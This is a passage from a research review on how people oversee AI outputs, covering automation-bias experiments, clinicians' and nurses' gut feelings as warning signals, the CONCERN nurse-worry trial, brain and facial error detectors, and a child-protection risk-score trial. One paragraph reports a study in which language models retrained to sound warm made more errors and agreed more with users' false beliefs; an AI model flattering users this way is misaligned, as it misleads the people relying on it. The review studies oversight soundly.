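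Among the participants who answered first, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but final answers were less accurate. These participants had often recorded the right answer about the heartbeat and then changed it to agree with the AI. Premise 1 was true for them, since they were right in many cases where the AI was wrong, but Premise 3 was false because they couldn't tell that their own judgement was better.

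Earlier evidence for cognitive forcing was more encouraging. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing each suggestion with an explanation did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

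The two results may differ because participants in the two studies trusted their own judgement to different degrees. Most people have some basis for defending an opinion about food. The heart-sound participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling, and they had just read that the AI was 96% accurate. Deciding first gives people an answer to defend, but they may still abandon it if they think the AI is better. The heart-sound study was also small, so it could have missed a modest benefit from deciding first.

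A hospital could still use people's first answers without asking them to revise those answers. In Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. In the heart-sound experiment, this would have kept the AI from changing participants' correct first answers.

### Warnings, scepticism and responsibility

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings about AI error on a made-up medical task in which people could see the right answer for themselves. In the first experiment, 175 students judged whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. For some students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others the rule was reversed. An imaginary AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on the 10 that had 40% dark cells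 and 60% light.

Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Students in the "20% wrong" group made the fewest mistakes on the 10 mislabelled samples. But they did significantly better than the uninformed group only on the last five of these samples, and the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some support for warning people about errors, but little evidence that one wording works better than the other.

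The uninformed students estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's, but they followed the wrong advice most often, so people can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising individual failures.

In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake when they later worked without the AI. The third experiment added a group who never had the AI's help. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning undid only part of the harm.

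Stronger instructions do not necessarily work better. Researchers told one group of people classifying images to remain sceptical of an AI's suggestions and check each one, and gave another group a neutral description. Wrong suggestions misled both groups about equally, and the group told to be sceptical gained slightly less from the right ones. That group read the instruction only at the start, and a reminder beside each suggestion might have worked better.

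Training has had mixed results too. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received advice with planted errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course might still have helped. Practice with a faulty system looks more promising. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of industrial process control in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards.

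Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether accountability makes people careful, as supporters of human review often expect. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and some only general information. Those who read about errors checked the applicants' details more, but those who read about their responsibility did not. Earlier studies in flight simulators, however, had found that responsibility reduced automation bias. Perhaps telling people they are responsible has little effect unless they expect to justify their decision to someone.

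People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. This is only a correlation, and more conscientious people might have done both anyway.

These remedies are all meant to change the reviewer's attitude, but none provides new evidence about the case. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the most successful form of help instead showed people search results and quotations and hid the AI's verdict.

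### Rejecting right advice

Making people more suspicious of AI also leads them to reject advice that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by relying on it more, and newer models would probably widen the gap. The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They might have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

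In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how good their own information was. But people also made less effort when the AI was confident.

This helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust AI too much or too little. Someone can look less carefully because an AI is present and still give its answer too little weight. They would then miss errors they could have caught alone, as the breast-screening readers did, and reject good advice, as the physicians with GPT-4 may have done. A warning that only lowers trust could lead people to reject more good advice without making them look more carefully.

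### When the same mistake comes from a person

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a tendency to follow advice from any source. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

Goulas and colleagues found that the label mattered in one direction only. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work that someone had supposedly marked 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too generous.

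| | Gap left after a "colleague's" mark | Gap left after an "AI" mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mark too generous by 3 points | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average. When the mark they reviewed was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had given the mark. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 0.3 points, or 22%. The unadjusted increase is about 14%. For generous marks, whether teachers thought the mark came from an AI made no statistically significant difference.

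The "AI" label had a real but modest effect. Under either label, teachers left roughly half or more of an error uncorrected, though simple counting would have revealed it, so the suggested mark influenced them much more than the word "AI" did.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept a harsh AI mark because strictness makes the AI seem competent, but their own data make this hard to accept. The analysis behind this explanation treats the AI label as raising teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, yet they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

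People can also follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes, which is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In one, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

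The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to find fraud in childcare benefits. They think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and the original effect may be less general than it first seemed.

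Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach studied 260 people who chose job candidates using an algorithm's scores. For some participants, the scores were biased against certain ethnic groups. About 60% of these participants did not report the bias even when the researchers asked directly. They still changed more scores than people who saw unbiased ones, so some of them probably noticed that particular scores were wrong without noticing the pattern.

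People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were less likely to notice the bias. This is a serious problem for the idea that human intuition will catch unfair decisions, because a biased score may feel right to someone with the same bias.

### What feelings do to a reviewer

Feelings can therefore hide errors as well as reveal them. Sympathy is the feeling supporters of human review most often hope for. Several of the Greek teachers wrote that an AI could not take account of illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year.

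An AI that sees only the exam paper will miss such facts, but they are not evidence that it marked the work incorrectly. The teacher might still have a very good reason to pass the child, but that would be a decision about what grades are for and should not be recorded as a corrected AI error.

Sympathy might also have made the teachers less accurate. They left a larger error in place when the mark was too generous than when it was too harsh, whichever label the mark had. They may have felt sorry for a pupil who deserved only 2 out of 10, but the experiment did not measure sympathy, and many people find very low marks uncomfortable to give.

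Software can also cause a reviewer's suspicion. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers grade the same essay with a report from an invented AI detector. Some teachers were told that AI had written 7% of the text, and others 87%. Those who saw the higher figure gave the essay lower marks for originality, language and even logical structure. Some reports also highlighted four conventional sentences in red, which strengthened the effect of the high figure on several of the marks. A teacher who felt suspicious of the essay might have been responding to the report rather than to the writing.

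A warm tone can put a reviewer at ease. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

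Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors, not whether people caught them. But if a kind answer makes reviewers less inclined to check, they would be less careful just where these models made more mistakes. Someone good at recognising emotional tone might resist this effect or might respond to it more strongly. Fluent writing could have a similar effect. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

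Much less is known about fatigue and stress. Researchers have looked for effects of mood on judges' decisions, but none of the experiments above varied how tired or stressed the reviewers were. Goulas and colleagues think that tiredness and time pressure could lead people to rely more on either the AI's answer or their own judgement. RSNA notes that radiologists in the mammography experiment spent less time on each image as they went on, which might reflect fatigue or practice.

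Unpleasant feelings can also make people check more carefully. In a 1990 experiment by Herbert Bless and colleagues, students recalled a happy or a sad event and then heard either strong or weak arguments for a proposal. The happy students found weak arguments about as persuasive as strong ones, while the sad students were persuaded mainly by strong ones. A reviewer in a slightly low mood might therefore examine an AI's reasoning more closely. But if the mood has an unrelated cause, the reviewer can't use it to tell which outputs to examine.

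The heart-sound experiment provides weak evidence that unease can sometimes track an AI's errors. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation became less confident in those first answers as the AI got worse, even though the answers were no less accurate and the researchers had chosen recordings of similar difficulty. This confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Participants may have sensed that something was wrong and blamed themselves instead of the AI.

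If so, they noticed the feeling but misunderstood its cause. In Mayer and Salovey's model, working out the cause is part of understanding emotions, the ability that was associated with better choices in the card games that Sambol and colleagues studied. This interpretation is tentative because confidence is not exactly an emotion, and judging 40 heartbeats in a row could lower anyone's confidence. Schlicker and colleagues describe the finding itself as exploratory. The interpretation would be fairly easy to test by telling some reviewers that repeated disagreement with an AI may mean that the AI has failed, and then counting how many of their right answers they keep.

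## Studies that use human unease as a warning signal

The participants in the heart-sound experiment may have felt that something was wrong without knowing what. Medical studies provide better evidence about such feelings, because many doctors and nurses recorded theirs before anyone knew what would happen to the patient. Most of these studies don't involve AI. They test whether unease provides information that a formal assessment misses, as it would have to if it were to help people correct an AI.

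### Doctors' gut feelings

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children whom doctors in Flanders saw with acute illnesses. After each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a "gut feeling" that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with serious infections, mostly of the lungs or kidneys.

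Doctors had a gut feeling about 120 children, including 13 of the 21 with serious infections. Its sensitivity, the share of serious cases that raised the feeling, was therefore 62%. Its specificity, the share of other cases that did not raise it, was 97%. Together these give a likelihood ratio of 22, meaning the feeling was 22 times as common among seriously infected children as among the rest. A ratio of 1 would mean it carried no information.

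The most relevant result concerns the 3,369 children whose examination suggested nothing serious, six of whom had a serious infection anyway. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of these six and with 44 of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Acting on every gut feeling might have caught two missed infections while raising 44 false alarms, which seems acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second examination. The ratio is a very rough estimate because there were only six cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 82.

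The strongest common trigger was a parent saying that this illness was different from earlier ones. The odds of a gut feeling were then 36 times as high. Convulsions, weight loss, faster breathing and the child not laughing also raised the odds.

This is some of the best evidence that emotional cues can reveal what an examination misses, since a doctor who takes a frightened mother seriously is responding to her emotion. But the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a gut feeling might come from a mother's unusual anxiety, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. A program could also use the parents' judgement if a doctor asked them whether the illness seems different and typed in the answer.

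Doctors did not always act on a gut feeling. They did not refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections at the first visit, though they had a gut feeling about four of those nine.

Other studies of children have been less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children with coughs in England. Clinicians who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, but after adjustment for other factors the feeling did not predict whether the child came back. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* is a study of feverish children in an emergency department, where gut feelings were of limited value, especially those of trainee paediatricians. The impression that a child was *not* seriously ill was more useful.

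### Gut feelings about cancer

Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies of general practitioners (GPs). The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times as high (interval 2.3 to 7.9) when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. But in more than half of the cancer cases (249 of 448), the doctor had recorded no gut feeling.

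Some of the association may arise because GPs investigate more often when they have a gut feeling about cancer. In one of the four studies, they investigated about 90% of patients when they had such a feeling and 31% when they did not. They would probably find more cancers in the first group, at least initially, even if the feeling did not predict cancer.

Unexplained weight loss often triggered GPs' gut feelings. GPs also described changes in a patient's colour, posture or manner of speaking, which they noticed because they knew the patient. A program would struggle to copy this contextual judgement without a record of how the patient normally looks. GPs who rated their own empathy highly were more likely to report using gut feelings, but that doesn't show that their feelings were more accurate.

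Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, studied 155 Spanish GPs and 1,487 adults with a new complaint. The GPs felt a "sense of alarm" in 22% of consultations. They felt it about 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months (the sensitivity) and about 21% of the other patients (a specificity of 79%), which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.8.

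The Belgian doctors had gut feelings about only 3% of the children they saw. This probably explains much of the difference, since a feeling that arises in one in five consultations does little to single out patients. Spanish GPs who said they enjoyed analytical thinking felt alarm more often. Faith in intuition made no clear difference, so alarm may depend more on thinking about a case than the phrase "gut feeling" suggests.

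### Nurses' worry

Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs that trigger this worry. They sorted the signs into ten groups, including changes in breathing, skin colour and mental state, restlessness, pain, and a patient who says they feel unwell. Another group is knowing that something is wrong without being able to say why.

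Few of these signs are emotional. Many are physical, and hospitals already measure some of them, such as fever or an irregular heartbeat. Restlessness, anxiety or "a look in the eyes" are closer to what supporters of emotional intelligence have in mind, though a frightened look may matter because it is a symptom rather than because the nurse sympathises.

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a rating of 4 had one of 40.4. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected deterioration and confirmed it in 77%. Nurses with more than a year's experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses.

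| Who was uneasy | About what | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian doctors, all children | Serious infection | 62% | 97% | 22.4 |
| Belgian doctors, children who seemed not to be seriously ill | Serious infection | 33% | 99% | 25.5 |
| Spanish GPs | Cancer or other serious disease within two months | 59% | 79% | 2.8 |
| American nurses, worry of 3 or 4 | Intensive care within 24 hours | – | – | 17.8 |
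| American nurses, worry of 4 | Intensive care within 24 hours | – | – | 40.4 |

Transfers to intensive care are rare, so most alarms are not followed by one, even at the highest ratio in the table. At the highest level of worry, the risk of transfer was 5.8% per day, compared with a baseline of 0.15%.

The nurses' ratios also partly reflect the nurses' own actions. When their worry rose to 4 during a shift, they called a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time, and that call could lead to the transfer that the worry was supposed to predict. The nurses could also see the patients' vital signs, so the ratios don't measure how much their worry added to that information.

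The Dutch study *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) covered 3,522 surgical patients, of whom 102 died unexpectedly or went unexpectedly to intensive or high-dependency care. Nurses had worried about these 102 patients more often than about the others, even when their vital signs had barely changed. A score based on vital signs would rank a patient who deteriorated above one who did not about 86% of the time, compared with 81% for worry alone. Adding the signs behind nurses' worry to that score raised the figure to 91%. This is good evidence that nurses notice something the vital signs miss.

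*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) describes what nurses did when they were worried about a patient. Nurses were worried on 605 of the 18,727 occasions when vital signs were normal. They called a doctor on only 62 of those 605 occasions, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. That is a much higher success rate than most alarms achieve, but the nurses chose which worries to act on, so it is weak evidence about the other 543 worries.

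Recording such worries is one way to keep them from being ignored. A health service in Melbourne told staff to ask parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs, according to InSight+ (2025). Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* reports that a parent's concern was as strongly linked to serious illness as an abnormal heart rate, breathing rate or blood pressure. But staff recorded an answer in only about a third of the 73,845 visits described in HealthDay's *Caregiver Concern Can Be Key to Identifying Critical Illness in Hospitalized Children* (2025). If staff asked more often when a child looked ill, the link might be different in visits with no recorded answer.

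### How CONCERN turns worry into a score

An American system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) collects worry without asking about it. It relies on the fact that nurses who are worried about a patient change how they work. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, describe the process:

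1. A nurse notices a small change, such as paler skin or slight confusion, and checks the patient more often than hospital policy requires. The nurse may also write extra comments in the record.
2. A machine-learning model processes the pattern of nursing records from the previous 24 hours, including their timing and content. It estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Rossetti and colleagues developed it on about 217,000 earlier hospital stays.
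3. The software shows the risk as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates it every hour. All the nurses and prescribing clinicians on the team can see it, and they can click on it to see the reasons for the rating.
4. The team decides what to do. The icon does not interrupt anyone's work, and the hospital's rules for calling help stay the same.

Suppose the nurse looking after the grey, oddly quiet man on the surgical ward takes his blood pressure at 2 a.m. and again at 3. Both readings are normal, so a score based on vital signs stays low. CONCERN might still turn yellow because nurses rarely wake a stable patient twice in a night. The surgeon would then see the warning before the morning round.

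### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues tested the system at four hospitals from two health systems in the north-eastern United States, for one year at each health system. They used cluster randomisation, assigning whole hospital units rather than individual patients to each group. Staff on 37 units could see the icon, and staff on 37 others gave usual care without it. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

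| | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |

The fall in deaths refers to instantaneous risk, the chance of dying at any given moment among patients who are still in hospital and have had no adverse event. The 95% confidence interval is a reduction of 22% to 47%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In absolute terms, deaths fell from 0.95% to 0.55% of stays, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one death avoided for every 250 patients treated. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

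Some of the published figures are wrong or misleading. Rossetti and colleagues describe stays as 11.2% shorter, but both their adjusted ratio and the average stays imply 8.6%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive, which is impossible because the great majority of patients receiving usual care already did. The figure may refer to how quickly patients went home. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says the trial showed that CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, but that figure comes from the team's previous research.

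The way the trial counted deaths is a more serious limitation. The analysis counted only each patient's first adverse event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. In the adjusted results, the CONCERN units had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. The counting method could therefore explain the entire fall in deaths only if nearly all the extra transferred patients later died. That is very unlikely, but it could explain part of the fall.

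The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any adverse event. If a red icon prompted some teams to discuss these orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients on CONCERN units, making the system look more effective than it was.

Patients often moved between units with and without the icon, and Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Because the other units had only their usual care, the trial can't separate the value of nurses' worry from the value of showing the whole team a coloured warning. A third group with an equally visible score based on vital signs would have helped to separate the two.

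### Criticism and later tests

In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, admires the trial but raises a practical problem. Charting habits differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. Nurses on a busy shift may take vital signs on time but enter them much later, so the record would show a lull just when the patient was getting worse.

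Gleason also points out that nurses are not the only source of the signal. A relative may rush to find a nurse, or a doctor may ask for more measurements. The extra records then reflect someone else's concern, or perhaps no feeling at all. So even if CONCERN saves lives, it provides little evidence about nurses' emotional intelligence.

Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, recommends that hospitals add intensive-care capacity before they adopt the system. This is sensible given the extra transfers in the trial, because an early warning is of little use to a patient who has to wait for a bed.

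Nurses might also change their behaviour once they know that extra checks can turn an icon red. Gleason thinks this could be good, because it gives them another way to express worry. But if nurses began to chart more for patients they weren't worried about, or avoided extra checks for fear of causing alarm, the model's old patterns would become less reliable.

Researchers have since tested the idea in other hospitals' records, though not in a second trial. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used data on 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 American hospitals. They counted how often staff recorded observations and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Two of the researchers had also worked on CONCERN.

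| Information used | Share of events caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and level of consciousness | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of records | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combination worked best, which supports the idea that charting adds information to the measurements, but it still missed nearly three-quarters of the events. Doctors also order more frequent checks for patients they already know to be very ill, so some of the added information may have come from those orders rather than from a nurse's unease.

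Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, looked for worry in the pager messages that staff at a Tennessee hospital sent one another. Their model used the ten most recent messages about each patient. They removed messages from the last three hours before a deterioration so the model could not succeed just by detecting calls for help.

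The messages alone predicted deterioration less well than the hospital's existing score. A model combining the two caught 25% of deteriorations in the next 12 hours, up from 17% with the existing score, and 10% of its alarms were right, compared with 4%. The comparison somewhat favours the combined model because it made predictions only when there was a new message. In 28% of cases, staff had sent no message in the 12 hours before the patient deteriorated, so the model had no recent message to use.

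### Supplying information is different from checking it

With CONCERN, nurses supply information to the software and do not audit its output. The trial therefore supports the claim that human concern contains information a machine can use, but not that reviewers spot bad outputs. If CONCERN showed green for a patient who was about to collapse, someone would still have to notice the error, and the trial did not measure how often anyone did. As in the MASAI trial of breast screening, the benefit may have come largely from the software directing people's attention.

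Unease that is too vague to justify an override can still raise the model's estimate slightly, and the model can learn from past cases how much weight to give it. But a hospital that replaced nurses' observations with automatic sensors might lose the information the system depends on.

### Brain signals that follow a machine's mistake

Some laboratory systems come closer to auditing because they try to detect a person's reaction to a particular mistake. When people see an error, their brain's electrical activity usually changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and can record it with electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

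In 2008, Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán tested whether software could recognise these brain signals one at a time. Five volunteers watched a simulated interface that sometimes responded wrongly to their commands. The software identified 79% of the errors and raised a false alarm after about 16% of the correct responses. That is impressive for a brain signal, but if only 1 action in 100 were wrong, about 1 alarm in 21 would be right.

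In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues connected a robot to software that looked for error signals in a volunteer's brain activity. The volunteer watched the robot begin to reach for one of two objects. If the software detected an error signal, the robot switched to the other object. Sometimes the software misread the brain activity, and the robot's wrong response then produced a second error signal. Later analysis showed that using this second signal greatly improved detection.

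The volunteers already knew which object was correct, so the experiment tested how well people can transmit a judgement, not how well they find errors. Having only two objects also made correction easy, because rejecting one meant choosing the other. An error signal doesn't show which of a robot's several alternatives is right, or what is wrong with a hospital program's diagnosis.

In 2018, some of the same researchers, led by Joseph DelPreto, gave a robot three possible targets and added sensors on the person's arm. The brain signal could stop the robot, and the person then gestured left or right to redirect it. The robot's success rate rose from about 70% to more than 97% in tests with seven people. But gestures could also stop the robot, so the improvement doesn't show how much the brain signal contributed.

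### Facial reactions to robot errors

In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), Maia Stiber, Russell Taylor and Chien-Ming Huang recorded people's faces with a camera, which is easier to use than an EEG cap, as they worked with a robot arm on physical tasks. They trained software to detect errors from small facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow or the start of a smile, and then tested it on different tasks and errors. These reactions could help to detect an error and work out when it happened, even when the robot had no face and did not talk.

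In an earlier exploratory study, Stiber and Huang found signs that people react faster and more intensely to more serious robot errors. Stronger reactions are probably easier to detect, so if this pattern holds generally, the mistakes a detector misses would tend to be the least harmful. But this depends on the person understanding how serious a mistake is, which is harder when a program moves a decimal point in a prescription than when a robot drops a cup.

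Researchers have since organised public competitions to compare methods. The first ERR@HRI challenge, in 2024, used recordings of people talking to a robotic coach. Teams analysed people's faces, voices and posture to try to detect robot mistakes, user awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. The 2025 edition used 16 hours of conversations with robots that ran on large language models, and the organisers scored teams on false alarms as well as accuracy.

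The 2025 organisers also labelled separately whether the robot had made an error and whether the user seemed to want to correct it. This distinction is useful because someone may look annoyed when the robot correctly refuses a request, or smile politely at a wrong answer.

### Unnoticed errors and privacy

A brain signal or facial expression can reveal an error only if the person has noticed it. When breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had also missed, there would have been no such signal to detect. A detector makes people's recognition of errors faster or easier to communicate, but it doesn't make them better at recognising errors.

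The detector measures a mismatch between what a person expected and what the machine did, so it would also pass on the person's mistakes. A doctor whose first impression is wrong may be surprised by an AI's correct diagnosis, and the detector could treat that surprise as evidence against the diagnosis.

Timing is another obstacle outside the laboratory. EEG software usually needs the time of a possible error so that it can examine the right half-second of the recording. That time is clear when a robot arm moves left instead of right, but it may not be when a medical summary contains a plausible but false sentence, because the reader might not doubt the sentence until two paragraphs later, or until after talking to the patient.

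Privacy is a strong objection to using these detectors at work. A camera or EEG cap has to record continuously to catch the occasional reaction to an error, so it also records boredom and reactions to colleagues or bad news. An employer could use the same recordings to judge who seems tired or uncommitted. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety purposes. A detector that stops a dangerous robot might qualify for the safety exception, but one that monitors an office worker reading loan applications probably would not.

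CONCERN is less intrusive because it uses records that nurses have to make anyway, though a manager could still use them to compare how often individual nurses check their patients. A stop button is often better than any of these detectors for someone who has noticed an error and has time to respond, because it sends a clearer signal and records nothing about the person's face or brain.

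## Field trials and records of overrides

People who check a program's output at work rarely find out quickly whether they were right to reject it. Economists and computer scientists have still tested such decisions in child protection, courts and hiring. The results seem to conflict. Child protection teams did well when they were free to ignore a risk score, but most bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations would have done better to follow them.

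### A risk score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with the child protection agency of a large Colorado county. Teachers, police officers and others report children who may be suffering abuse or neglect, and the agency can't visit every family. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers meet to decide which reports to investigate, and they choose about 30%.

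In the trial, teams received a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A statistical model trained on about 500,000 earlier records estimated the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a risk of 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation.

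Grimon and Mills randomised households so that teams could see scores for some families but not others. Over 17 months, the trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each team heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score, but training warned them not to base a decision on it alone. Workers recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

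The main results come from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report. The lower the p-value, the less easily chance alone explains the difference.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injury, per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits, per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
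| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Combined index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The number of investigations did not rise. The 21% fall in injury visits has a 95% interval that runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The combined index gives a clearer result, but Grimon and Mills had not decided in advance how to combine its six outcomes, and other reasonable methods gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1% either. The score had no clear effect on how often people reported the same children again or how often the agency removed children from home.

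Coding errors also disrupted the randomisation. Grimon and Mills left out 238 children whose group they could not establish, and they adjusted for a second error that affected children with no listed mother. But when the score failed to load for families who should have had one, their children fared about the same as those in the group without scores. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

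### What the teams did with the score

The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. Since none of these children were investigated, the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who didn't need an investigation. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children if the team had the score and 6% if it did not. The investigators did not normally see the scores themselves.

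This explanation depends on investigations being effective. About 70% of the children were in the group that the teams did not investigate, so their better results account for most of the overall fall in harm. If the teams had only moved riskier children into the investigated group, harm there should have risen. It did not, so the visits must have protected those children enough to offset their higher risk. That is plausible, but the trial did not directly measure the effect of a visit.

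The teams' notes give some idea of how the score changed their discussions. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody for about 63% of children, compared with 59% for teams without it. They used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", for about 69% of children, compared with 65%. Grimon and Mills infer that a ready-made summary of the family's history left workers freer to think about what had changed. But the differences are small, and teams may have used some of the extra words about the past just because they were discussing a score based on it.

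The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", but did not change where they contained neither. Reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss showed much the same pattern.

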